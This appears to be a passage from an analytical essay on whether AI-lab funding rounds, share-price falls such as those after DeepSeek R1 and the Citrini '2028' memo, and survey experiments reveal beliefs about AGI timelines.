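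Some of the money behind the orders comes from the cloud companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. When Amazon invests in Anthropic and Anthropic orders capacity from Amazon, the order is evidence of Amazon's expectations as well as Anthropic's. Oracle's customers had paid in advance about $11.4 billion of the $28.5 billion it spent between June and August 2026, according to ServerNews' *Oracle поставила более 300 тыс. GPU*, so its capital expenditure partly reflects the beliefs of whoever supplied that cash.

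Oracle's plans for later years are the best sign of an ordinary commercial motive at any of the five firms. At its investor day in October, Oracle (2026) forecast that its capital spending would peak in financial years 2027 and 2028 and fall in 2029. That decline is consistent with building capacity to fill existing orders, since a firm that expected another boom around 2029 would have reason to keep building. However, Oracle also had $125 billion of debt and had promised to limit how much more it would raise, so its lenders may have influenced the plan as much as its managers' view of AI did.

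## AI companies funded before they had a product

Amazon and Microsoft can cite their customers to explain their spending, but Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had ten employees and nothing to sell when investors gave it $1 billion in September 2024. Financings like this one are weaker evidence of timeline beliefs than they seem. Sales can't explain the valuation of a company without revenue, but investors with no view on AGI could still have had good reasons to pay the same prices.

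### What investors bought

A start-up's valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for their stake. If they pay $1 billion for a fifth of the shares, the valuation is $5 billion, including the $1 billion they invested. SSI's valuations may exclude the newly invested money, in which case investors got slightly smaller stakes than the table shows.

| Company | Date | Raised ($ billions) | Valuation ($ billions) | Share sold |
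|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | September 2024 | 1.0 | 5 | 20% |
| SSI | April 2025 | 2.0 | 32 | 6% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | 2.0 | 12 | 17% |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | 1.03 | 4.5 | 23% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 22% |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | 1.2 | undisclosed | – |

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded SSI in June 2024 to build a safe superintelligence. Business Day (2024) quotes his co-founder Daniel Gross, who wanted investors to accept "a couple of years doing R&D" before SSI brought anything to market. According to Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*, Sutskever's reputation and his team's novel approach attracted investors. SSI still had no product when it raised $2 billion in April 2025, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic was worth around $60 billion and xAI about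 $51 billion at about that time (Fortune, 2025), and both had products.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gives the company's valuation before the $2 billion investment, and the $12 billion that others reported includes it. The company had not yet released a product, but Murati promised one within months, according to McKay's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B Seed Round*. Her investors therefore had less reason than SSI's to expect a long wait for sales.

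Less than a month after announcing his departure from Meta, Yann LeCun sought funding for AMI Labs, which he had not yet launched, at a valuation of about $3.5 billion (Smith, 2025). The company raised $1.03 billion at that valuation, excluding the new money, when it was under three months old (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). AMI is developing world models, AI systems that understand physics and keep a lasting memory. Patience (2026), in *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*, lists its intended markets as industry, robotics and healthcare.

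David Silver, who led the DeepMind team behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025. Its mission is to "make first contact with superintelligence", according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), an announcement by Cooley, the law firm that advised on the deal. The company had no product, revenue or public roadmap (The Deep Dive, 2026).

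Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three Google colleagues in August 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) describes the company's aim as AI for difficult problems in machine learning, science and engineering. Head Topics' *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round for AI Research* reports that by December, Discovery Loop's AI agents had run more than 5,000 loops to try to improve its own models and infrastructure, and the company had begun sharing early results with a few companies.

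### From a price to a belief

The inference from these prices to short timelines depends on three claims. The first is that, because SSI has no sales, investors are paying for what it will build. The second is that they expect it to build AGI or something better, soon enough to give them a return. The third is that they paid over six times as much in April 2025 as in September 2024 because they had come to expect AGI sooner.

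SSI's lack of sales doesn't rule out commercial success as an explanation, because investors could look at other companies' sales. Reuters reported in February 2025 that OpenAI had earned nearly $4 billion in 2024, forecast $11.6 billion for 2025 and was in talks at a valuation of $300 billion. An investor who gave SSI a one-in-ten chance of reaching that valuation would value it at $30 billion, before discounting for the time it would take.

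OpenAI's success is therefore a confounder, because it both raises the price of start-ups that resemble OpenAI and leads forecasters to expect AGI sooner. Part of OpenAI's own valuation presumably reflects hopes for AGI. People who value SSI by comparison with OpenAI include some of those hopes in their valuation, even if they don't share them.

Investors may also be paying for people. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that Meta had offered to buy SSI while it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He refused, but Gross left for Meta. If large firms will pay for a famous team, investors have less to lose when its research fails. WBU's *Mira Murati’s AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12 billion* connects her fundraising with the competition for top AI executives. The premium for talent also extends to companies that don't promise AGI. *Miles Wang leaves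 OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the OpenAI researcher was in talks at a $2 billion valuation for a drug-discovery start-up with no name or product. An acquirer may want a team because its own chief executive expects superintelligence. In that case a belief about AGI affects the price even if the investor doesn't share it.

A fund can also profit by selling to a later investor. The shares that SSI's early backers bought were worth about six times as much on paper seven months later. Mirendil, an AI laboratory that launched in June 2026 at a valuation of around $1 billion, was reportedly in talks at $5 billion by September (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). To profit from such a rise, a fund has to predict what the next investor will pay, but it doesn't need an opinion about AGI. However, the venture capital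 firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backed SSI in 2024, invested again at a valuation of $32 billion. That would be an odd choice for a fund only looking for a buyer, although a higher price also increases the reported value of the shares it already owns.

Suppliers have another motive to invest, since the startup may buy their chips. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) reported Alphabet's investment in the same week that Alphabet's cloud business announced a deal to sell SSI access to its chips. In July 2026 Nvidia invested another $5 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says*, and SSI planned to increase its computing power tenfold with Nvidia's systems. Some of that money will probably return to Nvidia as chip sales. However, NVIDIA (2026) states that the company invested after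 getting "rare access" to SSI's research, so it may have been reacting to a capability gain that hardly anyone outside SSI has seen.

Sutskever, SSI's founder, doesn't have especially short timelines. Asked when an AI would learn as well as a human and then become superhuman, he told Patel "5 to 20" years, which means 2030 to 2045. About two thirds of that range falls beyond the ten years or so that a venture fund usually lasts. He had no plan yet for making money, and said SSI might drop its "straight shot" at superintelligence if timelines turned out to be long.

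### Two ways to reach $30 billion

Suppose an investor wants a return of 15% a year, so that a dollar received in five years is worth about 50 cents today. She thinks SSI has a 1% chance of building AGI within five years and being worth $6 trillion, and will otherwise be worthless. She would value the company at

1% × $6,000 billion × 0.5 = $30 billion

Another investor sees no chance of AGI in that time, but a 20% chance that SSI becomes an ordinary successful AI company worth $300 billion. He gets

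20% × $300 billion × 0.5 = $30 billion

A third investor could assign a 0.5% probability to AGI and 10% to ordinary success, and would also pay $30 billion. You therefore can't tell from the price which of these investors bought the shares.

Even the investor betting purely on AGI may not expect it soon. Her 1% could come from a 20% chance that anyone builds AGI within five years, a 10% chance that SSI is the company that does, and a 50% chance that shareholders get to keep the profits. She would then see an 80% chance that AGI comes later or never. She might also demand better odds because, as Chow and colleagues argued about saving, money is worth less to someone who expects to be dead or already very rich.

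The two investors would disagree if AGI forecasts moved five years later. A dollar in ten years is worth about 25 cents today, so her valuation would fall to $15 billion, while his would stay at $30 billion. If OpenAI's success began to look temporary and investors halved their valuation of an ordinary successful AI company, his valuation would fall to $15 billion and hers would not change.

The same arithmetic makes it unlikely that shorter timelines explain most of SSI's rise from $5 billion to $32 billion. At a discount rate of 15% a year, the expected date of AGI would have had to move about 13 years closer in seven months. At 30%, which is closer to the returns that venture funds hope for, it would still have had to move seven years. Yet over the two years to February 2025, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system moved only slightly. It is more likely that investors gained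 confidence in SSI or in AI companies generally. Reuters credits Sutskever with founding the team behind OpenAI's reasoning models, the first of which came out in September 2024, after SSI's funding round that month.

### A sceptic at nearly the same price

LeCun thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will not lead to human-level intelligence. If investors were paying for the prospect that today's methods will soon produce AGI, they should have given his company, AMI, much less than companies whose founders promise superintelligence, such as Ineffable. But the two European companies, each led by a famous researcher, raised similar sums within seven weeks of each other, and Ineffable's valuation was only 13% higher. With only two companies, a difference that small could have many causes.

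The comparison shows that investors will pay billions for a company that rejects the main route to AGI, but not that they think AGI is far away. An investor could believe that world models are the missing piece and that LeCun will have AGI by 2030. Sutskever's view of current methods is similar to LeCun's. He expects them to "go some distance and then peter out", so SSI and AMI are both bets that the leading companies are using the wrong approach.

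The two companies also had mostly different backers. Of the main AMI investors that Bloomberg names, only Nvidia is among SSI's reported investors. Each founder may have found the few funds that agreed with him. But people don't always invest according to their public views. Inc. Russia reports that LeCun personally invested in Discovery Loop, even though that company is trying to automate AI research.

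Ordinary fundraising arithmetic could also explain the similar prices. SSI (in its 2024 round), AMI and Ineffable each sold 20% to 23% of the company, roughly what investors often take in an early round. If a new laboratory needs about $1 billion for chips and salaries, and its investors want about a fifth of the shares, its valuation will be about $5 billion whatever the founder thinks of language models. The price also hardly changed between September 2024 and April 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic grew enormously. SSI's $32 billion valuation doesn't fit this pattern, so it most needs another explanation.

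If this is right, the influence of beliefs or commercial success should appear in the number of laboratories funded. Business Day reported in September 2024 that interest in funding such companies was generally waning. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, citing The Economist, reports that by October 2026 investors had put $23 billion into 29 new research laboratories founded over two years, and that fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial offering. The growth fits commercial success in the sector better than changing forecasts, since the Metaculus median for general AI hardly moved between February 2025 and July 2026. But more senior researchers also left large companies in this period, which gave investors more laboratories to fund.

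### Memoranda, contracts and later rounds

Funds commonly write an internal memorandum before they invest, and this would be the most direct evidence of motive. A valuation of SSI based mainly on a trillion-dollar outcome around 2030 would support the timeline explanation, while one set as a fraction of OpenAI's valuation would support the commercial explanation. However, the partner who writes the memorandum wants colleagues to approve the deal, so it may contain the most persuasive reasons rather than the partner's own.

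Contract terms would show how confident investors were in a valuation. Start-up investors usually buy preferred shares, which return their money before founders and employees receive anything. The investors who paid $2 billion at SSI's $32 billion valuation own about 6% of the company. If SSI later sold for only $5 billion, their stake would be worth about $310 million based on ownership alone, but the usual preferred terms would return their full $2 billion. They could therefore agree to a $32 billion valuation while thinking the company was worth much less. Product deadlines in the contract would suggest that they were counting on ordinary sales, whereas a promise to leave the researchers alone for ten years would be hard to explain unless they expected something larger.

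Later funding rounds could also test the explanations, if forecasts had changed since the earlier rounds. Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026, after the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI had moved later, but forecasters had probably not become more pessimistic. Nvidia and SSI also didn't announce a valuation, and neither Mirendil nor Discovery Loop disclosed its own.

A better test would compare labs over the same months, so that changes in the whole sector affect all of them. Suppose forecasters came to expect AGI five years later than before, while OpenAI's revenue kept growing. If investors back Ineffable because they expect superintelligence soon, its valuation should fall relative to AMI's, since AMI could still sell software to factories and hospitals.

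## The share-price falls of January 2025 and February 2026

Investors price a private laboratory only when it raises money, but they reprice listed companies every trading day, so their reaction to a single piece of news is easier to study. Two falls in share prices are useful because each separated causes that usually occur together. In January 2025 a Chinese laboratory released a cheap, capable model, which was a sign of AI progress but bad news for companies that sell AI chips. In February 2026 a small research firm published a fictional memo about the year 2028 that reported no new model or revenue figures. In both cases investors seem to have reacted mainly to changed expectations about who would make money, though their timeline beliefs may also have changed.

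### DeepSeek R1 and Nvidia

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, and cost developers about one twenty-seventh as much to use as OpenAI's comparable model. The computing to train R1's base model reportedly cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. GPT-4 cost about $79 million to train, according to Stanford's AI Index. Investors in January did not yet have the later analyses that raised doubts about DeepSeek's costs.

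On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $589 billion of market value, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as the largest one-day loss in stock market history. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%. Its companies were worth roughly $50 trillion in total, so Nvidia accounts for about 1.2 points of that fall, and the rest of the market hardly moved.

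Nvidia's share price rose almost 9% the next day but was still about 10% below its level before the fall. It nearly returned to that level in late February, fell again with the wider market in the spring, and passed its old level in June. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI models, weekly use grew about 110-fold between January 2025 and July 2026. Cheaper AI apparently led people to use so much more of it that total demand for chips rose.

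The timing of the fall is odd if investors were reacting to R1's capability. American markets were closed on the release day but traded for four days before the fall, and DeepSeek had published its training-cost figure in December. Public attention to DeepSeek grew over the following weekend. By 27 January its app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Investors may have needed a week to work out what R1 meant for chip sales, or they may have reacted only after seeing that other people were paying attention to it.

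The delay also causes problems for event studies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists 29 AI events and counts R1 twice, once for its release and once for its "market recognition" a week later. The second date is in the list because share prices moved on it. Choosing dates this way would make almost any news appear to have a large effect, because every share has some days when its price moves sharply.

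### Chips and dates

Investors clearly cared about Nvidia's commercial position. It's tempting to add that they ignored the date of AGI, but that doesn't follow. Nvidia's future sales depend on how much work people will have AI do, multiplied by the chips each unit of work needs. Suppose R1 convinced investors that AGI was closer, so they expected 20% more AI work, but also that each unit of work would need 31% fewer chips. Expected sales would change by a factor of

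1.20 × 0.69 ≈ 0.83

which is a fall of 17%. Investors who expected the same amount of work and 17% fewer chips would arrive at the same price. A cheap route to advanced AI can bring AGI closer and still hurt the company that sells the expensive route.

AGI forecasts are little help in choosing between these cases. On 22 February 2025 the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was slightly earlier than it had been two years before. That suggests forecasters had not become more pessimistic, but the reading came four weeks after the fall, so it can't show what they thought on the day. Björkegren's finding that forecasts move in similar ways around open and closed releases gives no reason to think R1 was an exception.

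A later Chinese release makes a better comparison. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was also close to the best models of its time, but it was not especially cheap. Running a standard set of tests cost 29% less with K3 than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If investors had cared only about how fast AI was advancing, the two releases should have hurt similar companies. Taboga's figures show that they didn't:

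| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese laboratories that sell models like K3. Before K3, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model on a widely used index. A cheap model lowered the share prices of chip makers, while K3, a good model at an ordinary price, lowered those of its closest competitors. We would expect this pattern if investors were valuing companies by their commercial position.

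Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused these moves. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July chip shares were already falling and fighting between the US and Iran had flared up again. These are good reasons to distrust the figures for Nvidia and the whole market, but they are less of a problem for Zhipu. It is hard to see why a war would make Zhipu's shares fall 35% while shares in Alibaba, which also makes AI models, fell 0.7%.

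### A memo from 2028

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known by its headline "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", appeared on Sunday 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak of October 2026. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the story, companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so other companies come under pressure and do the same. People also let AI agents shop for them. The agents compare every delivery app and avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments. This ruins the business models of companies such as DoorDash and American Express, while Nvidia still reports record revenue.

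The memo gives a date for AGI but no evidence for that date. In the memo, the best AI systems are "substantially smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" by mid-2028, about four years earlier than the Metaculus median for the first general AI system.

On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 821.9 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 fell 1%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone each lost around 8%. Uber, Visa and Mastercard each fell at least 3%, according to DePorre's *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down* (2026). A fund that tracks software companies lost 5%.

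Frank Flight replied on Tuesday in Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). He points out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. He expects adoption to slow as AI spreads, as it did with earlier technologies. He also sees computing power as a limit, because if companies tried to replace office workers all at once, its price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks.

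His last argument is about accounting. Whatever an economy produces, somebody buys, so

output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

If AI raises output from 100 to 105 while consumption falls from 70 to 65, the other three components of demand (investment, government spending and net exports) have to rise from 30 to 40. Output can't boom while total demand collapses. This is a good reply to the memo's story about the whole economy, but it offers little reassurance to someone who owns DoorDash shares, because delivery fees can disappear even if total demand holds up.

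Flight argues that AI systems which improve themselves quickly won't necessarily spread through the economy quickly. He hardly discusses when AI will reach human level, so an investor could agree with his whole argument and still expect AGI in 2028.

### Other news on 23 February

A one-day fall of 1% is common for the S&P 500. Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) reported that the index had fallen 1.6% on 12 February, also amid worries about AI. An event study of the index alone would therefore find nothing unusual on 23 February, so any evidence that the memo mattered has to come from which shares fell.

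IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000, and heise online's *Nervous stock markets* notes that the memo doesn't mention the company. But on the same day, Anthropic announced that its Claude Code tool could speed up modernising software written in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still rely on. IBM earns a lot from COBOL systems. The Dow is an average of share prices, and a $1 fall in any one of them lowers the index by about six points. IBM's fall of roughly $33 a share therefore accounts for about 200 points of the Dow's 822-point fall, which headlines blamed on the memo.

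Trade policy was another possible cause. Entrepreneur's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* says that uncertainty about it played a role, and Fintool (2026), a financial-data vendor, mentions President Trump's announcement of a 15% global tariff. Tariffs should hurt companies that import a lot, such as retailers and Apple, but DePorre names those as the day's safe havens. So unless importers had feared something worse, tariffs may have helped pull down the index but don't explain why DoorDash and American Express fell so far.

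Software shares had been falling for weeks. By Fintool's figures, the software fund ended 23 February nearly 30% below its level at the start of the year, but only about 4 of those 30 points were lost that day. ServiceNow, the memo's main example of a software company in trouble, fell 4.6%, slightly less than the fund. Being prominent in the memo therefore doesn't seem to have made a software company's shares fall further.

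Reporters had to explain the fall within hours. The Asia Business Daily's *S&P 500 Index May Drop 38% in Two Years* describes major news organisations collectively naming the memo as the key factor. Rennison (2026), in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*, wrote more cautiously that people cited it as one factor. If the index had risen 1% that Monday, the memo would probably have drawn little attention. A fair test of whether such writing moves share prices would include every alarming essay about AI, whatever the market did next. One by the AI executive Matt Shumer, posted earlier that month, had 85 million views by the end of February, while the Asia Business Daily reported 7.5 million for Citrini's memo.

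### An event study of the same days

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* applies its event-study design to this week. The sample is 31 companies: eight that sell IT services and maintain old systems, such as IBM and Accenture; 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems; and seven software and cloud companies for comparison. The abnormal return is the part of a company's return that the comparison group's return doesn't predict:

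abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × comparison group's return)

The paper estimates α and β for each company from the preceding months. It sets the event date at 24 February, by which time news of the COBOL announcement had spread widely, and adds up the abnormal returns over several days.

| | 23–25 February | 24–25 February | Difference: 23 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service companies | −6.4% | −0.9% | −5.5% |
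| Financial companies | −2.6% | +0.3% | −2.9% |

The first two columns are from the paper, and their difference shows that nearly the whole fall happened on Monday. The paper attributes the fall to Anthropic's announcement and doesn't discuss the memo or tariffs. That is plausible for the service companies, but cheaper modernisation should help the banks and insurers that pay for it, and they fell too. The memo is a better explanation for their fall, since it describes professionals defaulting on their mortgages and names American Express and Capital One, which are both in this group.

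Neither explanation is well established. The same news reached all 31 companies on one Monday, so they are closer to one observation than to 31, and the paper's standard errors are probably too small. The comparison group is also a poor one, because it includes Intuit, Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow, which lost between 4.6% and 8% that day. Anthropic had been promoting Claude Code for old systems since a webinar in August 2025, so, as with R1, prices moved some time after the capability became public.

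### Dates, losers or other traders

If the memo caused part of the fall, it could have done so by changing investors' beliefs about when AI will arrive, which companies will lose from it, or what other investors were about to do.

Some invented numbers for DoorDash show why the price alone can't settle this. Assume steady profits, a discount rate of 10% a year, and AI agents that would wipe the profits out on arrival. If they are certain to arrive in six years, the company is worth 44% of what it would be worth if the profits lasted forever. If they arrive in two years, it is worth 17%. An investor who was sure of six years and now gives a 13% chance to two years lowers her valuation by

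13% × (44 − 17) ÷ 44 ≈ 8%

Another investor has always expected the agents in six years but thought DoorDash would survive them. He now sees a 14% chance that it won't, and lowers his valuation by

14% × (100 − 44) ÷ 100 ≈ 8%

A third investor could sell without changing her mind about AI. Suppose she has to sell her shares by tomorrow. They trade at $100 and will drop to $92 if most other holders sell first. Selling today costs her $1 a share, so she should sell today if she thinks the chance of that drop is above one in eight. If everyone reasons this way, the market can be stable with everyone holding or with everyone selling. A public document can move it from holding to selling because each reader knows that the others have read it. Keynes made a similar point in 1936 when he compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by guessing which faces other readers will find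 prettiest.

Claudio Irigoyen of Bank of America explained the fall in much this way. *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him blaming crowded positions and "multiple equilibria", as in a bank run that starts with a false rumour. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, told Bloomberg that the memo was a "focus point" for investors who were already worried. He also said he wouldn't have made it free if he had expected it to move shares, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*. If only a few subscribers could have read the memo, it would have been much less useful to investors trying to guess what everyone else would do.

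If people sold only because they expected others to sell, prices should recover quickly. Rennison's figures for Monday and Tuesday are mixed. The Monday figure for IBM comes from Entrepreneur.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1% | +0.8% | −0.2% |
| Expedia | −7% | +5% | −2% |
| Datadog | over −10% | +1.5% | about −9% |
| IBM | −13% | +3% | −10% |

Expedia, a travel-booking company of the kind the memo describes as an early casualty, recovered about two thirds of its loss in a day. IBM, which was also affected by an announcement from Anthropic, recovered a fifth. This fits the idea that the memo caused a brief rush to sell, while the announcement changed what investors thought IBM was worth. Datadog, a software company, fits this explanation less well. Flight's reply may also have helped Tuesday's recovery by changing some minds about AI.

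Payment shares fell on Monday of that week over fears of AI. On Thursday the payments company Block said it would cut about 40% of its staff because of AI, and its shares rose nearly 14% the next day. Investors evidently didn't treat AI as bad for every payments company.

The evidence that the memo changed beliefs about dates is the weakest. Marcellus' *Long read The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* argues that a crisis as close as 2028 was enough to alarm a nervous market, which is possible but hard to check. In mid-March the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was still in 2032, so forecasters at least had not adopted the memo's date. According to CHRO Association's *The blog post that rattled Wall Street*, the economist Marco Annunziata thinks investors' real worry is that AI will pay off too slowly. But that worry should lower the share prices of companies building data centres,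 and it wouldn't explain the fall in DoorDash's share price.

Share-price moves in the following weeks can't settle the matter, because the US began attacking Iran on 28 February. Around 5 March, when Anthropic published a report on AI and jobs, the 16 financial companies in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* lost another 3.1% relative to the comparison group, while the service companies lost almost nothing. Investors may have been reacting to Anthropic's report, Citrini's memo or the price of oil.

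## Survey experiments on arrival dates and on using AI

Share prices can respond to a memo, a product announcement and a tariff on the same day, which makes their effects hard to separate. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly giving people different arrival dates for AI in a survey experiment. In one experiment, earlier dates did not make Americans more supportive of policies to protect workers. But the dates seem to have barely changed participants' expectations of when AI would take jobs, so the result is weak evidence about what people would support if they expected AI sooner.

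### 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group received no timeline. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reproduces the abstract of Menon and Zhang's article in *The Journal of Politics*.

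UC Merced's press release *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that each text described experts who predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. "Transformative" here therefore refers only to job losses.

Participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, and rated their confidence in those estimates and their worry about losing work. They also rated their support for policies including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation, and funding for job retraining.

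Comparing the 2026 group with the 2060 group isolates the effect of the date, because both groups read about AI taking jobs. Comparing all three groups that read about this threat with the control group tests whether reading about it matters at all. Shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss or support for any of the three policies. The clearest effect in the study came from reading about the threat, whatever its date. The three texts combined raised concern about unemployment, but not support for the policies.

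The press release has a different emphasis from the abstract. It begins by reporting that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but later reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry, perhaps because a distant date seemed more credible. Both can be true if the increases in the other groups were too small to be statistically significant. In that case, the 2060 text may not have worried people any more than the 2026 text did. The headline also overstates the result, because comparing worry between groups can't show that people don't worry.

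Neither the abstract nor the press release gives effect sizes or confidence intervals, but the sample size gives a rough idea of the precision. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people. For a policy that about half of them support, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 2 ÷ 610) ≈ 5.6 percentage points

Menon and Zhang may have done somewhat better than this by using finer answer scales or adjusting for participants' characteristics, but they could still easily have missed an effect of a few points.

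### Did the text change anyone's expected date?

A bigger problem is that a stated date can affect policy views through timeline beliefs only if readers believe it. To estimate the effect of the belief itself, we have to divide one difference between the groups by another:

effect of expecting AI one year sooner = difference in support ÷ difference in expected dates

Suppose every reader moves the same fraction of the way from the date they expected to the date in the text. If that fraction is 10%, a reader who expected 2045 ends up at 2043.1 after reading "2026", or at 2046.5 after reading "2060". The 3.4-year gap is 10% of the 34 years between the two stated dates, and it is the same whatever date the reader started with.

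Suppose the 2026 and 2060 groups support retraining equally, with a margin of error of 5.6 points. The table shows what that would imply about people who come to expect AI ten years sooner.

| How far readers move towards the stated date | Gap in expected dates | Possible effect of ten years' shortening on support |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 year | −55 to +55 points |
| 10% | 3.4 years | −16 to +16 points |
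| 50% | 17 years | −3 to +3 points |

The null result in the bottom row is strong evidence that timeline beliefs hardly affect support, but in the top row it is compatible with timeline beliefs changing most people's minds. The true ranges would be wider, because the gap in expected dates also has a margin of error.

The actual experiment was probably closer to the top row. UC Merced reports that the shorter timelines did not meaningfully change participants' estimates of when jobs would be lost, although people who read about AI's rapid development predicted automation somewhat sooner. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". Anyone who hopes to win support for a policy by publicising early dates probably can't do it with one paragraph. The result is much less useful for predicting what the public would want if it did adopt those dates.

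One possible reason readers' views didn't change is that many didn't believe the date, since the end of 2026 was less than three years away in March 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey found that the public tends to expect advanced AI later than specialists do. *When Will AI Transform Society* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports that the 1,026 Swedes surveyed placed AGI more than 20 years away.

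People may expect to lose their jobs to AI before AGI arrives. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. A translator who expects ordinary chatbots to take her work next year has no reason to change her mind when she reads that AGI will arrive in 2030.

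An average can also hide people's views changing in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, gave people in the US and Germany scientific information about automation and jobs. The information reduced concerns overall, but responses depended on what people already believed. Similarly, "2060" could reassure someone who expected to lose her job by 2030 and alarm someone who had never thought about it. Menon and Zhang asked participants for expected dates after they had read the text, and acknowledge that the survey can't track how an individual's views change.

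The date may also have changed beliefs about things other than timing. A reader of the 2026 text might conclude that job losses will be sudden and so want more government help. She might also conclude that it is too late for a retraining programme to do any good. If both happen, support could stay flat even though the date influenced her. She might also just decide that the experts are unreliable. Zhang co-wrote a 2018 paper about this kind of problem, *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*.

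Zhang's earlier experiments are a better test of whether changed beliefs lead to changed policy views. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), she ran three experiments in which greater awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) point out in *Rage Against the Machine* that the information she gave participants did change their factual beliefs about the risks of automation. Those beliefs were about how serious the risk was, not when it would arrive, but the results still make it more plausible that support would have stayed the same in 2024 even if participants had believed the dates.

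### Using AI and working for it

Other researchers have varied people's contact with AI instead of what they read about its future. Haslberger and colleagues did this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age UK adults who all had ChatGPT accounts. They asked 504 to use ChatGPT for three tasks and the other 537 to do the same tasks without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult passage. The survey typically took 28 minutes.

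ChatGPT users' perceived risk of losing their jobs over the next five years did not change on average, and their attitudes to AI improved. The researchers had expected both to get worse. Users were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think AI was beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat or want the government to limit some uses of it. Most users rated ChatGPT as useful, so its failures probably didn't reassure them.

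Using ChatGPT also clearly raised support for government-provided training, while the increases in support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs were less certain. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users felt safe themselves but worried about other people. The increase in support for training came entirely from men, whose average rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

Some of the null results on job risk also averaged together opposite changes in different groups. In the control group, 13% of women and 8% of men thought they were likely to lose their job to someone with better technological skills. Among those who used ChatGPT, 7% of women and 10% of men thought so.

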